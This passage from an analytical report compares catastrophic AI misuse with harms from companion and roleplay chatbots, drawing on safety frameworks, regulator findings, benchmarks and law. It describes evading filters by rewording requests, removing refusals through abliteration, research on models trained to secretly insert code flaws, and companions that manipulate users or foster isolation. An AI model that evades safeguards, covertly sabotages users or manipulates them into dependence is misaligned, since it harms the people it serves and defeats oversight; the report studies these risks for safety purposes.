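| Who is hurt | Other people, perhaps a great many | Mostly the user, sometimes a real person in the story |
| How often | Rarely | Rate unknown, but among many millions of users |
| How badly | Mass death or the failure of vital services | From embarrassment or dependence to, allegedly, death |
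| How quickly it shows | Usually soon after an attack | Over months, and perhaps never |
| Capability needed | Expert knowledge or skill | Fluent conversation |
| Main evidence | Tests of what models can do, and some real cyberattacks | Trials, surveys, lawsuits and leaked chats |
| What could stop it | Refusals, missing knowledge, monitoring, control of materials | Changes to the product, attention to the whole conversation, other people |

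Most of these differences follow from the user's intent. Someone who wants to make a pathogen more dangerous has to ask for help at some point. The attacker may reword the request or break it into innocent-looking steps, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, reports that this still works sometimes. But the attacker needs particular information, which the model can refuse to give. A lonely user might type only that it is late and nobody else understands her. Refusing to answer would be useless and possibly cruel. The risk is that the companion's replies, over months, will lead her away from other people instead of back towards them.

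Unlike most companion users, an attacker also tries to defeat the safeguards. Suppose a filter catches 90 percent of dangerous messages and its mistakes are independent. An attacker who tries ten wordings of a request has a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one through. When someone writes openly about suicide without trying to evade the filter, it catches nine messages in ten. An imperfect safeguard can therefore do a lot of good in a companion app if users state the danger openly, but sometimes they express it only within a story, as Sewell Setzer did in his last messages.

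Companies can learn from companion harms as they happen, because milder signs appear in large numbers. Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15 percent of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional attachment (a separate estimate from the identical figure for suicidal planning). About 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, or roughly 490,000 people if ChatGPT has 700 million weekly users. Although Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental illness, a company could change its product and see whether these numbers fall, a method it can't safely use for an engineered pandemic.

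Companion harms also require much less capable models than catastrophic misuse does. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The chatbot in the Belgian case ran on a version of GPT-J, which is too small to help much with laboratory work. People evidently became attached to models that weak, though a more capable companion might be more persuasive.

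Some harms fit neither category. Someone who asks for a sexual image of a classmate or blackmails people over their leaked chats intends harm, but only to particular people. Refusals can stop many such requests, so removing refusals plausibly increases this kind of harm more than it increases emotional dependence.

### Frequent harm against a rare disaster

Comparing the size of the two risks requires assumptions that nobody can check at present. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 100 million people use AI companions, and that the companions cause two deaths a year for every million users, or 200 deaths in total. Suppose also that AI models add a yearly chance p of an attack that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths from the attack is its probability multiplied by the number killed, so the two risks are equal when

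1,000,000 × p = 200, so p = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000.

On this measure, the attack is five times worse than the companions if p is 1 in 1,000, but the companions are twenty times worse if p is 1 in 100,000.

An attack could also kill far fewer than a million people, or far more. One way to represent this is a power law, in which the chance of an attack falls steadily as its size grows. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack that kills at least x people is

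P(x) = 0.01 × (100 / x)^α,

where x runs from 100 to a maximum of 10 million, and α determines how quickly the chance falls. The expected number of deaths a year is then

E = 100 × 0.01 + ∫ P(x) dx, from x = 100 to x = 10,000,000.

| Yearly chance of an attack that kills | If α = 1 | If α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 100 people | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| At least 10,000 people | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
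| At least 1 million people | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| **Expected deaths a year** | **About 13** | **About 630** |

Both columns assume a 1 percent chance each year of an attack that kills at least 100 people. If companions cause 200 deaths a year, that is about sixteen times the expected deaths from attacks when α is 1, but only about a third of them when α is 0.5. History would be little help in choosing between the columns, because in both of them 99 years out of 100 pass without such an attack. The ranking depends on how likely the very largest attacks are, and people who disagree about which risk matters more may be making different assumptions about that likelihood.

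Expected deaths also don't account for the people whom a companion makes lonelier or poorer, or for the possibility that a society would never recover from a large enough attack. They don't show where an extra hour of work would do the most good, either. A simple design change that halved the deaths from companions would save 100 lives a year, and working on it might be a better use of time than seeking a small and uncertain reduction in p.

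Judging uncensored models in particular would require counting only the part of each total that removing refusals adds. For example, if refusals would have prevented a quarter of the 200 deaths, running every companion on an uncensored model would account for 50 of them. No published study supports an estimate of that fraction.

### What safety frameworks cover

Several AI companies publish frontier safety frameworks, which are mostly voluntary plans for testing their most advanced models for severe risks and responding to what they find. Bengio and colleagues compared the versions in effect in December 2025. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI law, asks for similar testing and responses for the most advanced models.

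| Document | Severe risks it lists | Harm to companion users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Not listed |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; autonomous AI research; cyber operations, still under assessment | Not listed |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | The same four kinds of weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment | Only as far as manipulation covers it |
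| EU code of practice | The same four kinds of weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Only as far as manipulation or another large-scale risk covers it |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Weapons; cyberattacks; crime; manipulation; unreliable systems; loss of control; jobs; human autonomy | Discussed under human autonomy |

Some other companies' lists are broader. Cohere's framework includes child sexual exploitation and harm from ordinary use, and Nvidia's includes persuasion and large-scale unlawful discrimination. But Bengio and colleagues found that most frameworks focus on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI, and put less emphasis on some prominent harms, such as sexual images made without consent.

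These lists lend some support to the charge that AI companies neglect everyday harms. The frameworks' design also makes it hard for them to address companionship. A typical framework sets a threshold for a dangerous capability and commits the company to stronger safeguards if a model reaches it. But a companion can become more harmful without becoming more capable, for example if its maker starts rewarding replies that keep people from leaving. A test of the model's virology knowledge would not detect that change.

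Defenders can reply that the frameworks were built for rare, irreversible events. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) gives a general argument for handling different kinds of harm differently. It recommends testing models before release where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, monitoring harms that build up slowly, and responding quickly to harms that are frequent and spread fast. On this view, emotional dependence calls for a different process from bioweapons, and a company that leaves it out of a weapons framework isn't necessarily ignoring it.

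Other policies, including OpenAI's Model Spec and its version of ChatGPT for teenagers, do cover some of these risks. US state legislatures introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), hosted on the Virginia legislature's website. Bengio and colleagues also discuss AI companions at some length, even though they narrowed their 2026 review to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped subjects such as privacy and bias.

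This reply is reasonable for a company that runs its own chatbot, but weaker for minimally aligned models. A policy for teenage ChatGPT users has no effect on a copy of Dolphin running on somebody's laptop. The company frameworks have little effect there either, because they apply to each company's own advanced models. The frameworks are also less rigorous about dependence than about weapons. Companies have said in advance which test results on weapons would make them delay a model, but the three frameworks in the table contain no comparable commitment about dependence.

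Bengio and colleagues note that companies' safety frameworks typically lack explicit numerical thresholds even for catastrophic risk, unlike safety rules in aviation or nuclear power. A company that prioritises weapons risks over companionship risks may well be right, but its decision relies on a judgement about rare, extreme harms, and it has usually not written that judgement down.

### Manipulation

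Harmful manipulation is a risk in roleplay and companionship as well as in catastrophic misuse. Google DeepMind lists it as a form of misuse, a category that assumes someone is using the model to influence others. In experiments, AI-written text can change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written text. Bengio and colleagues describe real-world use of AI for manipulation as documented but not yet widespread.

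Companions would be convenient for propaganda because they already have the user's trust and may remember what frightens or flatters them, while a propagandist normally has to win a stranger's attention first. If a company with five million regular users were sold, the new owner could add a line to the system prompt telling every character to speak warmly of one political candidate. Changing the vote of one user in a hundred would move 50,000 votes. The users would see no advertisement and might never notice a change. This case is invented, but Character.AI's bankruptcy showed that relationships and chat histories can pass to a new owner.

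A companion can also manipulate people without anyone planning it, which may explain the guilt-inducing farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found. A company that looks only for malicious users would miss this, because the user is the one being manipulated. Tests for manipulation therefore need to include ordinary conversations in which the simulated user only wants to say goodnight.

Refusals are a poor defence in either case. The owner in the example doesn't need the model to write anything it would normally refuse, since praising a politician is legal and common. An uncensored model would be easier to use for cruder purposes, such as threatening the user, but these would be easier to notice.

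### One model for fiction and for crime

The two risks are hardest to separate in the model itself. A hobbyist who abliterates a model so that it writes a more convincing fictional murderer also makes it more likely to write malware. A developer can instead train a model to write violent fiction but refuse to help with weapons, though this takes more work than running a ready-made abliteration tool.

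The same models end up in both kinds of product. *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, found 32 listings about such models on three underground forums. Erotic roleplay was one of the main uses there, alongside writing malicious code and hacking. The study classes sexual roleplay and storytelling as cybercriminal activities, which overstates the overlap, since much of this material involves only fictional adults. 10a Labs classed 25 percent of the applications it found as explicitly malicious. It also found Telegram bots that used uncensored models for sexual roleplay and others that used them for cybersecurity work.

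However, a model without refusals must also be capable to help with a serious attack, and the models that hobbyists run at home are mostly small. Removing refusals from a model that can't plan an attack on a power station doesn't give it that ability. Removing them from a very capable model is more dangerous, but such a model can be too large for a home computer. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, has about 3 trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits per parameter, it takes up around 1,500 gigabytes, compared with about 12 for the compressed Dolphin model described earlier. A criminal could still run it on rented servers or find a hosting company that does little to check how its customers use its models.

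Some capable models can be misused without being uncensored first. In July 2026, the British and American government institutes that test advanced AI jointly assessed Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3's safeguards didn't block attempts to exploit software flaws or carry out offensive operations. K3 was well behind the leading American models but ahead of other open-weight ones. A model can therefore be minimally aligned on hacking when its maker releases it, regardless of whether it would write a sex scene.

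One way to judge these models is by their marginal risk, the harm they add beyond what people could already do without them. Another uncensored 8-billion-parameter model probably adds very little to the risk of cyberattack, because thousands of similar ones exist. For companionship, the right comparison is with whatever the user would have done instead. An uncensored model that replaces an evening of talking to ChatGPT adds only the difference in risk between the two, but it may add more if it replaces a phone call to the user's sister.

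Bengio and colleagues point out that the marginal risk of each release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing. If every new model adds 5 percent to the risk that existed when it came out, then after ten releases the risk is 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 times what it was at the start, even though no single decision looked dangerous. Open weights make this worse because developers can't recall them.

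### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If a model never learned how to make a weapon, it would need no refusal on the subject, and removing its refusals would do less damage. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They had a language model compile a list of telltale terms from about 24,000 documents on hazardous subjects, then used software to search the training data for those terms. In the stricter version, the software deleted every document that contained at least two of them, about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a classifier also checked the flagged documents in a later stage and restored the harmless ones.

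The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data. The models trained on filtered data did much worse than the others on questions related to biological threats, but about as well on tests of other knowledge. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one small adjustment to the model's parameters). The models still resisted learning it. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within several hundred steps. The researchers concede that an attacker who can manage 10,000 steps could probably manage more, but they think good data would be hard to get. Even the fairly harmless material they used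 as a stand-in came from a project that cost more than $200,000.

A clear gap in the method is that the filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when the researchers put it in the prompt. An attacker could exploit this by connecting the model to a search tool, though anyone who can find the passage could also read it without a model. The experiments also mainly measured factual knowledge in fairly small models, not whether someone could build a weapon.

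This approach looks promising for fiction. A thriller writer needs a frightened technician and a missing vial but rarely needs a working protocol, so a filtered model that never refuses might write the scene as well as any other model. O'Brien and colleagues didn't test storytelling, and a filter that deletes documents for containing two suspicious words could also remove some novels about epidemics. Still, their results suggest that a model can lack the technical knowledge to help someone do terrible things without refusing to write about them.

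Filtering offers much less protection to companion users. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for propensities, which are general tendencies in how a model behaves. In earlier experiments, models trained on data with toxic text removed were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour, perhaps because they had seen too few examples to recognise it. Flattery, jealousy and pleading are also propensities. A developer can't stop a model from begging someone not to leave by deleting a few documents, because that behaviour is common in ordinary fiction and in everyday life.

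Hacking skills are harder to filter out of a model than virology knowledge. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related material from K3.1 Pro's training text and from the simulated tasks it practised on, while keeping its general coding skills. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of tasks and the released version solved 81 percent. The older K3 had solved 33.3 percent, so the cuts prevented only about a sixth of the 57.2-point increase that would have occurred without them.

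The effect was small for two likely reasons. First, K3.1 Pro is K3 with more training, so the cuts couldn't remove anything K3 had already learned. Second, finding a flaw in a program depends heavily on understanding programs, which Moonshot wanted the model to do well. Knowledge of a particular virus is easier to separate from the rest of biology than hacking is from the rest of coding.

Moonshot wanted only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a marginal-risk standard. By its count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, the strongest open rival in the comparison, scored 85.7 percent. The cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above that score to below it, so Moonshot met its standard on this test. But a criminal who had been using K3 can now use a model that solves more than twice as many of the tasks.

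### Does dark fiction change a model outside the story?

When a model plays a murderer in one conversation, its parameters don't change, and the role doesn't carry over to the next user. Training on such conversations might have lasting effects, and some companion companies train models on their users' chats.

Some reason for concern comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model learns one narrow bad habit and then behaves badly in unrelated situations. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on thousands of examples in which an assistant put security flaws into a user's code without mentioning them. When asked about other subjects, the model sometimes praised tyranny or gave dangerous advice. The team also trained a version on the same flawed code, but with examples in which the user explicitly asked for insecure code for a security class. That version didn't show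 this broader misbehavior.

The comparison suggests that a bad example's effect depends partly on what it implies about the assistant. Secretly sabotaging a user implies malice, while supplying flawed code for a lesson implies helpfulness. If the same holds for fiction, training a model to write a cruel character at a novelist's request might be fairly safe, but training it to be cruel to the user with no sign of a story might be riskier. Companion chats are often closer to the second case, because a long relationship may contain few reminders that the partner is a character.

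The effect is also uneven. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on test questions before the narrow training could help predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. The training also shifted the model's activity in similar ways on the training examples and the unrelated test questions. The same collection of dark stories could therefore affect two models differently, so a developer can't assume that a safe result for one model applies to another.

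The evidence in *Story Imprinting* is more relevant to fiction, since the assistant did show traits of the characters in its training stories. But this doesn't establish that violent or sexual stories make a model dangerous. The pre-training data of every large model already includes thousands of descriptions of murder, and the assistants that developers build from these models don't generally try to harm people.

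No published experiment appears to have trained a model on dark fiction and then measured its behaviour elsewhere. Researchers could train three copies of a model on the same violent scenes, written as third-person stories for the first, as roleplay with a clearly fictional frame for the second, and as messages addressed to the user with no frame for the third. They would train a fourth copy on equally long scenes without violence, to separate the effect of the violence from the effect of extra training. They would then give all four copies ordinary tasks, such as coding or advising someone about a quarrel, and check for sabotage or cruelty. The results would matter beyond roleplay services because companies reuse models, as Venice did when it made its roleplay model the default.

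## Which safeguards do roleplay and companion services use, and do they work?

Roleplay and companion services try to keep children out, filter both the user's and the model's messages, show crisis messages and limit long sessions. These measures work best when the danger is explicit. They often miss harm that sounds affectionate, such as a companion telling someone that she needs no other friends, and they often flag dark fiction by mistake.

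The most detailed account of what services do comes from Australia's regulator, eSafety. On 16 October 2025, it required Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI to explain how they had protected children from July to September that year. It did not test their answers. eSafety also asked how often each safety tool made mistakes. Chub AI had no error rates, Nomi no longer recorded them, Chai rated its tools only as high, medium or low, and Character.AI said its methods did not produce such a figure. The answers are therefore better evidence of which safeguards existed than of how well they worked.

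| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models used | 33% own, 52% commercially tuned, 15% community-tuned | 44% own, 22% commercial as released, 33% commercially tuned | 17% own, 67% commercial as released, 17% community-tuned | All community-tuned; Chub tuned 56% of them further |
| Checks on users' messages | All models | None on 22% of models | For self-harm, half of models | Keywords for child abuse only, on 56% of models |
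| Checks on replies | All relevant models | All relevant models except one run by a partner | For child abuse material, half of models | None |
| Referral to help when it detected self-harm | Yes | No, according to eSafety | No | No; it did not look for self-harm |
| Safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | None dedicated | None dedicated |
| Later changes | Age checks; no open-ended chat for minors | No free chat in Australia | Promised more age checks | Left Australia |

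The companies also differed in how they screened their tuning data. Character.AI and Chai said they searched it for child abuse, self-harm and pornography. Chub AI searched for child abuse material in the tuning data of only 11 percent of the models it tuned, and did not search for self-harm.

### Age assurance

Age assurance means any method of verifying, estimating or inferring a user's age. During the three months eSafety examined, none of the four services had a robust method. They relied on app store ratings or on the age users typed in. Apple's store applied its age checks only if a parent had switched on parental controls. When Chai found a user below its minimum age, it took no action, while the other three services said they banned or suspended the account.

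Character.AI later built a stronger system. Fortune (2025) reported in October that the company would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and, until then, limit it to two hours a day, with the limit shrinking over time. Software now estimates each user's age. PiunikaWeb, citing a Character.AI employee's Reddit post, reports that anyone the software classifies as a minor is immediately moved to the restricted version, and that adults can appeal by sending a selfie to Persona, an age-checking company, and then an identity document if the selfie is inconclusive.

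According to Techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*, the estimate of a user's age depends partly on which characters they chat with. This is a doubtful clue in fiction, because the software might mistake an adult who loves a cartoon set in a school for a minor, or a fifteen-year-old who prefers a divorced detective for an adult.

RoboRhythms' *Character AI Age Verification When the Selfie Locks You Out* describes adults who can read their old chats but not continue them. It relies on users' complaints, so it can't show how common the problem is, but even a low error rate would affect many people. The attorneys general who opposed the sale of Character.AI's data counted about 19 million American accounts not registered to minors. If the software wrongly flagged 5 percent of them, 950,000 account holders would have to prove their age or lose their chats. The company could set the software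 to flag fewer adults, but it would then miss more minors.

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues against age verification and blanket bans and favours parental controls and targeted safeguards. Parental controls spare adults from handing over identity documents, but they depend on parents knowing which apps to control, and the parents of a child who uses a companion in secret may not know.

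The other services took cruder steps. Since 8 March 2026, Chai has required Australians to pay for a subscription before they can chat, which keeps out children who have no way to pay. Chub AI at first hid some characters from Australian visitors but showed them the message "Please use a VPN" (software that disguises a user's location), so it was hardly enforcing its own restriction. It later blocked Australians altogether. eSafety presents this withdrawal as a response to its inquiries, but dates it to 1 October, two weeks before the formal notices.

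### Limits written into the character

A service can restrict which characters users create or find. Nomi blocked words and descriptions that would produce a character who seemed to be a minor, and it did not let users share their characters. Chai used software to flag characters as unsuitable for children and remove them from the public feed and the default search. Character.AI offered minors a smaller selection of characters.

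These limits apply only to the opening description, so a character who passes the check as an innkeeper may become a cult leader later in the story. Keyword blocks can also reject harmless fiction, such as a family drama whose narrator has a ten-year-old daughter.

### Checks on what users and models write

The simplest check is a blocklist, which searches for forbidden words. A classifier estimates how likely a message is to be harmful, and may use the surrounding conversation to do so.

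None of the four companies used sentiment analysis, software that judges whether a text is positive or negative. Chai called it "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling" and said the company tried to classify the user's intent instead. Chai's objection is reasonable, since a reader can enjoy a sad scene. But intent is also hard to judge in roleplay, where a sentence may express what the character wants, what the user wants or both.

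eSafety's report doesn't make clear how much output Nomi checked for self-harm material. One passage implies that Nomi left 17 percent of its models' replies unchecked, and another implies that it checked only 17 percent.

*AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 AI models as judges of whether 2,123 real Replika conversations, posted on Reddit by users, were harmful. A human annotator, helped by the models' answers, had decided which ones were. Depending on the model, the judges wrongly flagged 3 to 90 percent of the 465 harmless conversations. In one of these, a user and Replika acted out a scene in which a man drags the user away, and some judges labelled it physical aggression.

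When the judges labelled a conversation as sexual content, 19 of the 20 were right at least 80 percent of the time, but none reached 80 percent for manipulation. The judge with the fewest false alarms, a small Qwen model, put only 53 percent of conversations in the right category.

The false alarm rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Ren and colleagues selected conversations that at least four of six screening models had already flagged. Their definition of harm also includes sexual conversations that the user enjoyed, so a service that copied it would treat erotica that adult users wanted as a safety failure.

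Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CompanionSafe*, trained a detector called CompanionGuard specifically for companions and compared it with general ones. Its error rates can be worked out from the published scores. The test had 528 harmful examples and 329 safe ones. CompanionGuard classified 630 of the 857 correctly, so it made 227 errors. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.7746. If T is the number of harmful examples it caught, then

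0.7746 = 2T / (2T + 227), so T ≈ 390.

It therefore missed 138 harmful examples and wrongly flagged 89 safe ones. The same method gives the other rows.

| Detector | Harmful examples missed | Safe examples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, with its usual rules | 77% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, with rules for companions | 54% | 19% |
| CompanionGuard | 26% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, a general model | 6% | 73% |

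A service that used GPT-5.6 Luna this way would catch nearly all the harm but make many stories impossible to finish. Llama Guard would rarely interrupt but would miss three quarters of the harm. The test was unusually hard because Liao and colleagues made many of the safe examples by cutting conversations off just before the first harmful reply. An AI judge also labeled the examples, so some of the apparent errors may be the judge's.

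### Crisis messages

Crisis messages direct a user who may be suicidal to a helpline or other support. Character.AI showed them when a user's message matched a list of terms about suicide or self-harm, and for minors it also ran a classifier on the model's replies. eSafety found that Chai, Nomi and Chub AI did not direct users to help, although it also reported Chai's statement that its substitute model offered self-harm support resources.

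General chatbots respond reliably to plain statements of suicidal thoughts or intent. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested chatbots with 15 opening messages that each made such a statement. The researchers used each message to start ten conversations with every chatbot, and sent further messages if the first reply had no referral. Every conversation eventually included a referral. But users don't always state their intent directly. In his last exchange, Sewell Setzer spoke only of coming home to a character.

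Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, found something similar in real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. One user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's safety classifier did not trigger. A long-running story can work like this code because its words have meanings only the user and the character share.

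Most of the researchers work for Ash's maker, but their audit is one of the few that measured both missed cases and false alarms. An AI judge searched 20,000 stored conversations for signs of suicide risk or self-harm, and clinicians reviewed a random 600 without seeing its results. The clinicians found six real cases. The judge had flagged all six, along with five of the other 594 conversations. Its false alarm rate was only 0.84 percent, but five of its eleven flags in the sample were false.

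False alarms make up a larger share when real crises are rarer. If p is the share of conversations with a real crisis, s the share of those that the detector catches and f its false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are false = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + sp].

Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of real crises on three services, each with 100,000 conversations. The first column uses Ash's rates of crises and false alarms, and the other two use invented rates for roleplay services. In the last column, users write a lot of dark fiction, which raises the false alarm rate to 5 percent.

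| | Mental-health chatbot | Roleplay service | Roleplay service with much dark fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real crises | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Crises caught | 900 | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | 832 | 839 | 4,995 |
| **Share of alarms that are false** | **48%** | **90%** | **98%** |

Whether a service can tolerate 98 percent of its alarms being false depends on what each alarm triggers. Showing a helpline number beside the story would take a novelist a few seconds to read and might reach someone in danger. Locking the account or calling the police 4,995 times by mistake would be much worse. If staff spent five minutes reviewing each alarm, they would need about 420 hours to find the 90 real cases.

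### Breaks and session limits

Character.AI notified minors once they had spent an hour on the service, before it introduced the two-hour limit and then the ban. Time limits are easy to enforce and don't require software to interpret the story. But time is a crude measure of risk, because a writer may safely spend six hours on a chapter and a person in crisis may come to harm in ten minutes.

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people became attached to a warm chatbot after talking to it for only 5 to 10 minutes each weekday, so a two-hour limit would not have affected any of them. Such a limit may still protect sleep and schoolwork, but eSafety's findings include no measurements of either. Adults would probably accept a dismissible reminder more readily than a compulsory break mid-scene.

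A complete ban on minors avoids further harm from the chats, but it can cut off a relationship that a teenager values. Character.AI gave its users less than a month's notice. That was better than Replika's sudden change in 2023, but still short for someone who had talked to the same character for a year.

### Human review and reports to authorities

Character.AI's 37 safety staff included 16 moderators, 11 of them contractors. The company had about 20 million monthly users, or about 1.25 million per moderator. Nomi had seven employees in total and said they shared the safety work.

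Over the three months, Character.AI confirmed 3,164 reports about pornography, 1,527 about child sexual exploitation and 642 about self-harm. Nomi, a much smaller service, confirmed four reports in all. A low count is poor evidence of safety, because users have little reason to report a private scene they asked for. All 47 of Chub AI's confirmed reports concerned drawings and came from trusted flaggers, which are outside bodies with recognised expertise.

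The companies also handled attempts to create child abuse material very differently. Character.AI reported known material in users' prompts, but not new material, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American body that receives such reports. It banned or suspended users if the model produced new material, but not if they only asked for it. Nomi suspended repeat offenders for seven days, which eSafety considered inadequate. Neither Nomi nor Chai said it reported anyone. Chub AI said it reported abuse images and deleted the accounts involved.

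Fiction makes reporting harder because laws on text about invented children vary between countries. A mistaken report could also lead police to investigate an innocent writer. But a company that never reports anyone may miss a user who is describing a real child.

Monitoring also creates sensitive records. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) cites a statement by California's attorney general that the data in the company's bankruptcy sale included risk scores for users the company had flagged. Nobody has published how accurate those scores are. If false alarms were as common as in the roleplay examples above, many of the scores would be for people who had only written a dark story.

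### How companions behave over several turns

Liao and colleagues also tested how ten models behave as companions. They created 1,300 combinations of a user, a matching character and a situation that might provoke a particular kind of harm. One AI model played the user and pressed for the harmful behaviour. The model under test saw only its character card and the conversation. The researchers ran separate conversations of one, three, five and seven turns. An AI judge, which agreed closely with human annotators, checked them for harm.

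On average, 9.8 percent of one-turn conversations and 28.1 percent of seven-turn conversations contained harm. In 84 percent of the harmful seven-turn conversations, the first bad reply came after the opening turn, so a test that stopped after one reply would have missed them.

The increase doesn't prove that models become more likely to give a harmful reply as a conversation continues, because more replies mean more chances to fail. If every reply had an independent 9.8 percent chance of being harmful, 1 − 0.902⁷, or about 51 percent, of conversations would include a harmful reply within seven turns. The real figure was much lower, perhaps because the models handled some situations easily however long they lasted. Seven turns is also very short for a conversation with a companion.

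The rate varied widely between models. After seven turns, it was 5.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 57.9 percent for Qwen3-32B, although both were ordinary models with their safety training intact. Even GPT-5.6 Luna failed in 27 percent of the situations about infidelity, averaged over the four lengths. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found a similar spread, from 2.3 percent unacceptable replies for Claude Fable 5 to 58 percent for GPT-5.4.

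Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested finished products instead of bare models. They had an AI model play nine people with problems such as depression, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder. The simulated users first got to know the companion, then discussed risky situations for up to 15 turns each. Replika's replies were harmful 15.2 percent of the time, and Character.AI's were harmful 35.7 percent of the time.

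Replika gave no harmful replies when the depressed users described active suicidal thoughts, but 46.9 percent of its replies were harmful when they talked about withdrawing from other people. One reply was, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." No blocklist would catch that sentence, which would be unremarkable in a love story. Replika supported or echoed the user in 90.9 percent of its replies and set a boundary in only 1.4 percent.

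Character.AI did worse than Replika even though it had told eSafety that it checked every message and reply for abuse, self-harm and pornography. Those checks may not stop a companion from agreeing too readily. The exact rates are uncertain because the AI that labelled Replika's replies disagreed with human annotators about 13 percent of the time.

### Can the application layer make up for missing refusals?

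The application layer is everything a service adds around the model, including all the safeguards above. Developers who use minimally aligned models can argue that limits belong there, because the model can then write freely while separate software blocks what the service forbids. This argument is strongest for narrow, recognisable content. A service for adults could allow explicit romance and still block sexual scenes with child characters, and the judges in Ren and colleagues' test were good at recognising sexual content.

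It is weaker for harm that depends on the relationship. Suppose a service runs Qwen3-32B behind a detector that, like CompanionGuard, misses 26 percent of harmful replies. If each harmful conversation contains one such reply, the detector would reduce the seven-turn rate from 57.9 percent to

57.9 × 0.26 ≈ 15 percent.

That is still almost three times the rate for GPT-5.6 Luna with no detector, and the service would also interrupt many harmless scenes. An uncensored model might have a higher rate than Qwen's to begin with, but none of these tests included one.

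The audit of Ash provides more direct evidence. Clinicians confirmed 80 conversations involving suicide risk or self-harm that the separate safety classifier had missed. In 77 of them, the chatbot itself had given the user crisis resources. A model not trained to do this could have left users without crisis resources in all 80 conversations instead of three.

A detector also can't write a better reply, so the service has to show something else when it blocks a message. Chai's substitute model could work well, but the service then relies on a safety-trained model for the conversations where the first model is unsafe. The approach also depends on whoever runs the service. Character.AI's chief executive said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that the new owner is committed to its safety standards, but an owner can quickly loosen a filter.

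People who run a model on their own machine also control the application layer, and no company can check their age, notice a crisis or review a report. Makers of programs such as SillyTavern could still include a crisis message that is on by default. CompanionGuard, with about 8 billion parameters, is small enough to run on many home computers, which would keep the conversation private. It might help users who never thought to switch it off, but those who chose an uncensored model to avoid interruptions could disable it in seconds.

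## What does the law require, and whom can it reach?

Laws on AI companions mostly apply to the service that offers the character to the public. They rarely reach the model's developer or the site that distributes it, and they have little effect on someone who runs a model at home. The American companion laws regulate what a service provides, not how its model was trained, so a service can lawfully use an uncensored model if the rest of the product complies. Criminal law can reach the user, but countries treat written fiction very differently.

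### Companion services in California and New York

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. An operator is anyone who makes a platform for such chatbots available to a user in California, regardless of the company's size or location. Video game characters are exempt only if they keep to topics related to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sex.

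Every operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and publish the details. It must also say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled. Only if the operator knows that a user is a minor does it have further duties, including a reminder every three hours to take a break, and reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexual images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. This wording leaves a gap for roleplay, because a chatbot could narrate a sex scene without doing either.

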